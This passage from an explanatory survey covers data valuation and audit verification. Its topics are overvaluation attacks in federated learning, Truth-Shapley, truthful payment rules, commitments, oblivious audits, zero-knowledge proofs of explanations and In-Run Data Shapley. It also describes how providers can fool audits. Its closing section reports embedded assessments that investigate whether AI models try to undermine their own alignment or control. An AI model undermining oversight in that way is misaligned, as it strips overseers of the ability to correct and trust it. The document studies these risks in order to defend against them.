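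Strong monotonicity ensures that a contributor never loses when its marginal contributions rise, but it treats inflated contributions the same as real ones. Weak coalitional monotonicity only stops a coalition from gaining by understating its joint score. Reallocation-proofness doesn't apply, because A's own worth has changed.

### Using the wrong data in valuation runs

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*, study clients who overstate what their data adds. (They are not the team that proposed Asymmetric Data Shapley.) In their setting, each client divides its data into blocks, and the server values every block separately. To do this, the server requests many training runs in which a client should use only some of its blocks.

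In the earlier example with three interchangeable batches of records, one batch earns 24, two earn 36 and three earn 42. Client A owns two batches and client B owns one, so A is due 28 and B 14 when the server values each batch separately. A can raise its total by 2 in each of four runs.

| Training run | True score | Reported score | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of A's batches alone | 24 | 36 | Trains on both of its batches |
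| Either of A's batches with B's | 36 | 24 | Corrupts its batch so that it adds nothing |

A now receives 36 and B receives 6. The finished model hasn't changed, because the server trained it before the valuation began.

For the Shapley value, Zheng and colleagues work out which lie pays in each run. Let M be the total number of blocks and Mᵢ the number that client i owns. If a run uses a set of blocks S, of which Sᵢ belong to client i, then raising the run's score by one point changes the client's total value by

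$$\beta_i(S) = \bigl(|S_i|\,M - M_i\,|S|\bigr)\,\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}$$

This is positive when the client owns a larger share of the blocks in the run than of all the blocks, and negative when that share is smaller. A owns two thirds of the batches, so it gains by raising the score of a run that uses only its data and by lowering the score of a run where it supplies half the data.

Weak coalitional monotonicity doesn't prevent the second lie. When A lowers the joint score of one of its batches and B's batch by 12, those two batches lose 2 each, but A's other batch gains 4, so A gains 2 overall. The axiom restricts only the combined Shapley value of the coalition whose score changed, and A's other batch is outside that coalition.

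The attack also works against several other linear valuation methods, including leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley, a semivalue with adjustable weights. Under leave-one-out, for example, a client can spoil the run that omits one of its blocks, making that block look indispensable.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks, including predicting apartment rents and classifying images and news articles. Three clients shared 9 to 11 blocks of data, and one randomly chosen client cheated. Depending on the training algorithm, the clients sent the server trained models, numerical representations of their data, or predictions on a public dataset. The attack raised the cheating client's Shapley value in all 21 combinations of task and algorithm. The next table gives the average changes.

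| Method | Cheating client's value | Other clients' total value |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | +77% | −90% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | −35% |
| Banzhaf | +51% | −71% |

These are symmetric percentage changes, usually calculated by dividing the change by the average of the old and new values. By that definition, a 77 per cent rise means that a value grows to about 2.25 times its original size.

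If the server hides which coalition it is scoring, it still has to tell each client which of that client's blocks to use, and the client can estimate the rest of the coalition. Hiding the coalition reduced the average gain in Shapley value from 77 to 52 per cent, while the gain under leave-one-out stayed at 97 per cent. In ordinary centralised training, the server can prevent the attack by collecting the data and doing the runs itself, but federated learning rules this out by design.

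Inflated values can also damage later models if the server uses them to choose data. When the server kept only blocks with above-average Shapley values, the attack reduced the resulting model's performance by 8.3 per cent on average and by 38.7 per cent in the worst combination of task and algorithm.

### Truth-Shapley

Zheng and colleagues call a valuation method truthful if each client expects honest reporting to maximise its own value and minimise the total value of the others. They assume that each client believes the full dataset it contributed is the best it has. Under that assumption, a linear method is truthful if and only if it treats the runs a client takes part in as follows:

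- if the client should use only part of its data, the score affects neither its own total value nor that of the others;
- if the client should use all of its data, a higher score never lowers its own value or raises the others' total.

The ordinary Shapley value of separate blocks violates the first condition because it uses the partial-data runs that A exploited. Truth-Shapley satisfies both conditions by calculating the values in two steps.

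1. Treat each client's full dataset as one player and compute the clients' Shapley values.
2. Divide each client's value among its blocks with a second Shapley calculation. In this game, a set of blocks is worth what the client would have received in step 1 if it had contributed only those blocks.

In the batch example, step 1 gives A 27 and B 15, as in the earlier market with one account each. Step 2 then gives each of A's batches 13.5. If A lies about the runs that use only one of its batches, it may shift credit between them, but its total stays at 27. The shift could still matter to A if the server uses the block values to decide which data to buy next.

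Truth-Shapley keeps efficiency and linearity but weakens symmetry. Symmetry still holds between whole clients and between blocks of the same client, but not between blocks of different clients. B's batch therefore receives 15 while each of A's receives 13.5, although all three are interchangeable. Truth-Shapley weakens the dummy axiom in the same way. That axiom gives a player with no synergies exactly what it would receive alone. Zheng and colleagues prove that Truth-Shapley is the only method that satisfies efficiency, linearity and the weakened forms of the other two axioms.

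In their experiments, the attack changed no client's Truth-Shapley value. This follows from the test's design, because the simulated attacker lies only in runs where lying would raise its value, and there are no such runs under Truth-Shapley. Without an attack, Truth-Shapley worked about as well on average as the ordinary Shapley value for selecting data. When the server kept blocks with above-average values, the resulting models scored 66.1 with Truth-Shapley and 67.5 with Shapley. The gap was much wider in one test with handwritten digits, at 64.4 against 78.6.

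Truth-Shapley doesn't solve the opening example. A and B each have one dataset there, so the method gives the ordinary Shapley value, and an overstated score still gives A 0.35 and B 0.25. The proof excludes this case only by assuming that A has no better data for its separate run. Zheng and colleagues argue that a self-interested client would put better data into the joint model. The example supports them, since A would receive 0.35 even if the better data left the joint score at 0.6, and more if the score rose. But a client may have data that it can use in a private test and not in a product, such as records licensed only for research. Zheng and colleagues also leave open the case of a client that wants both to damage the joint model and to collect a reward.

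As before, A can raise its honest total to 28 by using false names to register its two batches under separate accounts. Each account can also use the other's batch when the server asks it to train alone, so A can collect 36 again. The Faithful Group Shapley Value removes the gain from splitting accounts by valuing every record separately, but in federated learning this brings back the runs with partial data. Neither method is enough for a federated market in which clients can both open extra accounts and misreport their training.

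### Scoring data on a hidden test set

Contributors can also overstate their data's value when they hand it over, for instance by adding copies. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, address this by changing the utility function. A trusted mediator keeps a test set T* that no contributor has seen, and scores a coalition's data D by how much they raise the log-probability that the model gives to it:

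$$v(D) = \log p(T^* \mid D) - \log p(T^*)$$

Logarithmic scores reward honest reporting of beliefs. Suppose a contributor's data imply an 80 per cent chance that a patient has a disease. A model that predicts 80 per cent has an expected log score of −0.50. If the contributor submits several copies of the data, the model treats them as extra evidence and might predict 95 per cent. By the contributor's own beliefs, the expected score then falls to −0.64.

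Sim and colleagues prove that this incentive carries over to the Shapley value and every other semivalue. If the other contributors are honest, a contributor maximises its expected value by submitting data that reflect what it knows. The proof covers Bayesian models, which start from a stated prior belief and update it with the data. The parties must agree on the model and the prior, and each contributor may have only one identity. They leave federated learning to future work, and warn that accuracy would be a less effective score because a contributor can alter a model without changing the model's most likely answers.

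They tested the method on four datasets, including heart-disease records, with three contributors each. One contributor tried five lies:

- withholding half of its data;
- adding errors to the outcomes;
- submitting three copies;
- inserting mislabelled artificial examples;
- adding noise to the features.

Honesty gave that contributor the highest average Shapley value on every dataset. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to the test outcomes, some lies scored better than the truth, because they made the model less confident.

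Earlier truthful rules could be unfair. One pays each contributor according to how well its data predict the others' data. With two contributors, this always gives both the same payment, because their datasets are equally informative about each other. In a test with two contributors, the new method gave a Shapley value of 0.098 to the one with 400 data points and 0.066 to the one with 300.

The guarantee is harder to keep when the budget is fixed. If three clinics divide $48,000 in proportion to their values, each clinic's submission also changes the total that the market divides by, and the proof no longer holds. Sim and colleagues therefore require the parties to set a price per unit of value in advance. The total bill then depends on the data, and if the market caps each payment, a dishonest contributor may earn as much as an honest one. In one experiment, honest data and triplicated data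 both reached the cap.

A market without an independent test set can hold back part of each contributor's data and score everyone else on it. To keep contributors from gaining by misreporting, the method must ignore each contributor's score on its own test data. Two equally useful contributors may then receive different payments, because the market scores them on different test sets. A contributor can also lower the others' payments by supplying a misleading test set.

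All of this assumes that the mediator has no stake in the result. A developer that contributes data and also holds the test set could choose data that fits it, so in an audit someone else would have to hold the test set.

### Prices that encourage sellers to report their costs honestly

Contributors may also lie about what it costs them to share data, including the loss of privacy. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) examines a market where sellers report their costs and a platform chooses how much data to buy from each to maximise the buyers' benefits minus the reported costs. In a simulated market with three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 per unit made the most profit by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. Dividing the data's value fairly therefore doesn't make sellers report their costs honestly.

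Fan and colleagues turn to two payment rules from auction theory. Let f(c) be the amount the platform buys from a seller who reports a unit cost of c. The Myerson rule pays a seller who reports ĉ

$$P = \hat c\, f(\hat c) + \int_{\hat c}^{\infty} f(u)\,du$$

Suppose a dataset is worth 10 to the only buyer, and the platform buys it if the reported cost is at most 10. Under the Myerson rule, the platform pays the seller 10 for any report up to 10, so a seller whose true cost is 5 has no reason to exaggerate. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule pays each seller the amount by which its presence benefits everyone else, which is also 10 here. Fan and colleagues prove that the two rules agree when nothing restricts how the platform allocates data. They also prove that the Myerson payment is the smallest that keeps sellers honest without leaving any of them worse off.

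Paying sellers enough to keep them honest can cost the buyer more than the model is worth. Suppose two datasets are worth 10 together and nothing separately, and each costs its seller 2. Because the model is useless without both, the VCG rule pays each seller 10 minus the other's cost, or 8. The buyer would pay 16 for a model worth 10, whereas Shapley payments would add up to 10. Fan and colleagues show that buyers can make the VCG payments without losing money if the sellers' data overlap enough that their combined value is at most the sum of their separate values. They have no solution for data that are worth more in combination.

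In the opening example, where the data overlap, the VCG rule pays A and B 0.2 each if sharing costs nothing. This is what each adds to the other, and the buyer keeps the other 0.2. A can no longer raise its own payment by overstating its separate score, although a false score of 0.5 would still cut B's payment to 0.1. But if the market scales the payments up to distribute the full 0.6, the false score gives A 0.4 and B 0.2, so A gains more from the lie than it did under the Shapley value.

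These rules also assume that everyone knows how much the data improve each buyer's model. Fan and colleagues prove that if buyers keep this information private, no payment rule can always keep both sides honest, leave nobody worse off, avoid a deficit and achieve the most efficient trade. When only the developer buying the data can measure the improvement, it can lower its bill by understating what the data added.

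## Checking that the attribution was computed from the real model and data

A developer that measures the value of data in private can report any figure it likes. The auditor can check the figure most directly by repeating the calculation. For a small model, the auditor needs only the model file, the background data, the list of features, the code and the random seed. The exact SHAP calculation described earlier, with ten features and 100 background rows, needs about 100,000 model outputs per applicant, which is a modest amount of computation for a credit model.

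A matching result shows that the developer calculated the Shapley values correctly for the game it submitted. The Shapley axioms protect people affected by the deployed system only if that game also meets several conditions. The audited model must be the one that makes the decisions, and each player must be a separate party. The developer must have fixed the background data, features and utility function before seeing the results, and nobody may have chosen the random samples after seeing them. Many developers refuse to hand over their models, so auditors need ways to check these conditions and the arithmetic without full access.

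### Tying the explanation to the deployed model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company with a confidential model can cheat. The company can use one model for decisions and another for explanations, switch models for particular customers, or change the model after the audit. The paper's remedy begins with a commitment, a short string that the company calculates from the model's weights and publishes in advance. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the company cannot later find different weights that fit it.

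If the auditor may see the model, it only needs to compute a cryptographic hash of the file it receives and compare it with the published hash. If the model must stay secret, the company has to supply, with each decision, a proof that the committed weights produced both the decision and the explanation.

Publishing a commitment is easy, but it binds the company only to some model, which may not be the one it uses for customers. The auditor therefore needs to compare the committed model's outputs with decisions obtained outside the audit, such as letters that real applicants received. This comparison can also reveal a separate rule that changes the model's scores before the bank acts on them.

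### Test cases that the provider cannot single out

Without a commitment, the auditor can only send queries, and a provider that recognises them can answer them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer fraudulent advertisements than the public did.

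Godinot and colleagues study audits of demographic parity, which compare how often two groups receive a favourable decision. A provider can easily fool such an audit. With 400 test cases split equally between the groups, it can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

Their protocol, published in August 2026, hides the test cases in a larger set.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
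2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and 0 everywhere else. The provider combines this list with its table of answers without being able to read it, and the auditor decrypts the result.
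4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups from the retrieved answers.

The retrieval is fast. A query took roughly a millisecond on a 128-kilobyte table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds on an 8-gigabyte table.

To catch false answers, the auditor also includes k cases whose true answers it already knows, for instance because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each known case has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one change is

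$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

For the hidden audit, n is the size of the whole candidate set. The next table shows detection rates for a provider that wants to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 known cases. Godinot and colleagues calculated these rates from their formulas and did not observe them in trials.

| Data and protected attribute | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
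|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Reoffending, gender | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit-card default, marital status | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

With only five known cases, the highest detection rate in the hidden audit was 20.5 per cent. Detection is also weak when one group is small, as in the hate-speech data, where the smaller group makes up 8 per cent of cases.

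Hiding the test cases may help less than the table suggests. The candidate set is twice the size of the audit set, so the provider has to change twice as many answers to achieve the same reduction. The number doubles again because the provider is assumed to remove its entire gap to guard against an unlucky sample. But the theorem behind this assumption gives a number of changes that is sufficient to pass, and fewer may be enough. For reoffending and race, a normal approximation suggests that about 94 changes would give the provider an 80 per cent chance of passing, with a detection rate of about 75 per cent. A provider that accepted a 50 per cent chance of passing could change the same fraction of answers as in an ordinary audit, with the same risk of detection.

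The protocol tests a fairness measure, not attributions, but Godinot and colleagues expect it to work for other measures if the auditor can bound the effect of a single changed answer. For SHAP, the candidate set would have to include mixed inputs, and the provider sees every candidate before answering. A model could give harmless answers to all unrealistic inputs without knowing which ones the auditor will retrieve. The auditor would still need the query-filtering defences discussed earlier, or known answers to some mixed inputs.

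### Fixing the data, players and utility in advance

A developer can commit to background data, a list of features or a utility function, just as it can to a model. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a data market. In its example, a company running a market for hospital records divides $1 million among the hospitals and secretly moves 5 per cent of it from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital sees only its own payment, and privacy rules prevent the regulator from using the patient records to recompute the values.

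In ZK-Value, each hospital gives its records to the market operator and publishes a commitment to them. The buyer does the same with the test data. The operator must later prove that its values follow from exactly these datasets, so it cannot substitute others undetected.

A commitment fixes the inputs but doesn't make them suitable. In the earlier lender example, one choice of background sample reduced the SHAP value of age to zero. If the lender commits to that sample, every later check will confirm that zero is correct. A developer can also search for a favourable utility function, as Diehl and Wilson describe, and then commit to it. A commitment rules out such a search only if the developer makes the commitment before getting access to the data.

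Commitments don't establish identities either. A clinic that registers two accounts can publish a valid commitment for each, and the operator can then prove that it correctly calculated both accounts' Shapley values. The market has to collect evidence of ownership separately. A commitment also can't stop a contributor from crafting data to raise their score, a threat that Wang and colleagues consider. It only prevents the contributor from changing the data after committing to it.

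### Random samples that neither side controls

When a developer estimates Shapley values by sampling, it can repeat the estimate with different random seeds and report the one it likes best. Each result comes from a correct run of the agreed method, so an auditor who repeats the calculation with the reported seed will get the same number.

The three clinics can illustrate the size of the problem, although nobody would need to sample with only six joining orders. Clinic C is due $8,000. An estimate from 100 random joining orders has a standard error of about $825. If the developer owns clinic C, runs the estimate with 100 seeds and reports the highest result, C's reported share would average about $10,100. With 10,000 joining orders per estimate, the same selection would raise it to only about $8,200. More samples reduce the gain, but each one requires further model scores.

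ExpProof prevents the search by having both the company and the customer contribute to the seed. The company commits to a secret random number during set-up. The customer sends another with the query, and a public hash function generates the samples from the sum of the two. The company chose its number before seeing the customer's, and the customer never learns the company's, so neither can choose the samples. The company then proves that it used them. It can also commit to the method's other settings, such as the number of samples, which a dishonest company could otherwise adjust until the explanation looked harmless.

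This takes little extra work, but someone independent must supply the second number, because a customer who colluded with the company could try several. The auditor must also refuse, or at least record, any request to start again after a supposed technical failure, because each restart gives the company another draw.

An auditor who can run the model can more simply recompute the attribution from a new sample and check whether the reported value falls within the expected sampling error.

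### Proving the arithmetic without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about the data. The party that holds the data writes the calculation as a long series of simple operations on whole numbers and produces a file showing that each one was done correctly. Anyone can check the file much faster than they could repeat the calculation.

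ExpProof uses such proofs for LIME. Fitting LIME's simple weighted model inside a proof would take a lot of computation, so the company fits it outside the proof and proves only that the result is close to the best possible fit. To show this, it supplies a lower limit on the error of any fit. If the reported fit's error is very close to this limit, no other fit can have a much lower error.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets about income and credit, with 300 sampled inputs per explanation. Proofs for the standard version of LIME took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. Proofs for a version that first searches for the nearest input with the opposite decision took almost five minutes to produce. The models were very small, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units each or forests of five or six trees. Rounding the networks' weights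 for the proof reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

ExpProof doesn't cover SHAP. An exact SHAP calculation of the size mentioned above needs about 340 times as many model outputs as these LIME explanations, and the proof has to cover every output. KernelSHAP may be more practical because, like LIME, it fits a weighted model to a limited number of sampled inputs.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot detect a corrupted model. A developer can train a model to discriminate while producing innocuous explanations, and the proof will certify that the explanations are correct for that model. Yadav and colleagues suggest that preventing this requires a proof of how the developer trained the model. Godinot and colleagues report that other researchers have built such proofs for the fair training of decision trees. They also mention secure hardware, which runs a program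 in a protected environment. Secure hardware requires the auditor to trust the manufacturer instead.

For training data, ZK-Value proves Shapley values directly, but for a simplified game. The operator draws random planes through the space of records and sorts records into buckets by which side of each plane they fall on. A record gains or loses value depending on whether the test examples in its bucket have the same label. The parties must also fix the choice of planes, since different planes produce different buckets.

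Generating the proofs took between 6 seconds and 2 minutes 15 seconds on ten datasets of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 records. Two image datasets with 50,000 and 60,000 records took 38 and 24 minutes. Checking a proof took at most 4.6 seconds, but the proofs ranged from 356 megabytes to over a gigabyte. General-purpose proof software did not finish even the smallest dataset within an hour.

The method is this fast because it does not use the model that the buyer trains. Its values measure how useful a record is to a classifier that compares neighbouring records. As the earlier comparison of learning algorithms showed, another algorithm can rank the same data differently. Wang and colleagues corrupted some records and tested how well the values identified them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report scores within 0.033 of those from an established nearest-neighbour method.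 Their figures support this for mislabelled records, but for records with noisy features the differences ranged from 0.076 worse to 0.156 better. Neither test shows that the payments match what each record adds to the buyer's model.

A rival system, ZK-DV, comes closer to the real model by proving values based on training a small neural network. According to Wang and colleagues, its largest reported test used only 256 images and took about 50 minutes per seller. The buyer must also show its test data to the sellers, who could then tailor their data to it.

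### Estimating data values from one training run

None of these proofs of data value comes near the scale of a large language model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system for proving that DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, produced a given output, and describes even that proof as computationally intensive. No auditor could afford the retraining that ordinary Data Shapley would require for such a model.

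Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind ZK-Value, avoid retraining in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* by valuing the data while the developer trains the model. At each training step, the software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error, or loss, on a batch of examples. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each step as a separate game. The worth of a subset of the batch is how much the loss on a validation example would have fallen if only that subset had contributed to the adjustment. Because the Shapley value is additive, an example's values at all the steps add up to its value for the whole run.

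For small steps, the calculation is simple. Let η_t be the size of step t and g_t(z) the gradient for example z just before that step, which gives the change in the example's loss for a small change in each parameter. The value of training example z is then approximately

$$\phi_z \approx \sum_{t\,:\,z \in B_t} \eta_t\; g_t(v) \cdot g_t(z)$$

where B_t is the batch at step t and v is the validation example. An example earns credit when it moves the parameters in a direction that also helps with the validation example.

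Suppose a model has two parameters and a step size of 0.1. The validation gradient is (2, 1), and the batch contains one example with gradient (3, 0) and another with gradient (−1, 1). The first example receives 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and the second receives 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. Their total, 0.5, is approximately how much the step reduces the validation loss.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method by training a small GPT-2 model on the Pile, a large collection of text. The simple version of the method took hardly longer than normal training. A more accurate version, which also accounts for interactions within each batch, took about twice as long. It estimated how much each step changed the loss to within 4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the simple version. The more accurate version gave about 16 per cent of the texts a negative value. When they removed these texts and trained again,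 the model needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same loss.

In-Run Data Shapley suits an audit in one respect, because it values the data's contribution to the model that the developer actually trained, while retraining measures an average over the models that the same procedure might produce. But its Shapley game also differs from the retraining game, because every step starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced. It therefore does not measure what a clinic's data could have achieved alone. The simple version also ignores synergies within a batch, so if a contributor uploads every record twice and the developer trains on both copies, each copy receives its own credit. The more accurate version reduces the value of similar examples, but only when they appear in the same batch.

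The order of the data also affects the values. For a mathematical validation text, general web pages had a positive value in the first training steps, then a negative one, and ended near zero. A developer that contributes its own data could schedule it for the stage when its value would be highest.

Another choice is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The formula above assumes stochastic gradient descent, but developers of large models usually use Adam, which scales each change according to past gradients. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent as a substitute for Adam and found that it worked well in practice. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. When they retrained models on subsets of the data, the values under the two optimisers had a correlation of only 0.06. They report the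 correlation between the substitute's values and true contributions under Adam as 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another, so the size of the error is uncertain. Values from their own formula for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 with the true contributions, and training kept about 95 per cent of its normal speed. An auditor should therefore require the formula to match the optimiser the developer used.

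To check In-Run values, an auditor would need several records from the run:

- the parameters at each step, or at enough saved checkpoints to reconstruct the steps;
- the examples in each batch, in order, and the step sizes;
- for Adam, the two running averages that it stores for every parameter, which triple the size of a checkpoint;
- the validation data, preferably with evidence that the developer fixed them before training.

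With saved checkpoints, an auditor can also approximate Shapley values for validation data chosen after training, which prevents the developer from tailoring the run to a known test. But a developer that kept only the final model cannot supply those checkpoints later.

If the developer published commitments to its checkpoints and batches during training, the auditor could pick steps at random afterwards, rerun them and recompute the values without repeating the whole run. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, checking 300 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This scheme is an inference from how the method works, and nobody has tested it on In-Run values. The auditor would have to tolerate small numerical differences between machines, and a developer might hide small changes within that tolerance.

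### The access that outside assessors received in 2026

Such an audit would have to take place inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, including some information about training, and wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

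Redaction had a large effect on one of the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

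OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, describes its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people will spend four months at OpenAI, with limited access to training, evaluations and internal deployment, to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

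These arrangements show that companies will let outsiders work with confidential material, but their stated subjects are safety and the pace of research, not credit for training data. Even Apollo Research's access to training might not include the batches, checkpoints and optimiser records that an attribution audit requires. An agreement for such an audit would have to name those records, take effect before training begins, and settle what the auditor may publish. If the developer could redact the data values or the evidence behind them, contributors would have to rely on the auditor's word that their payments were right.
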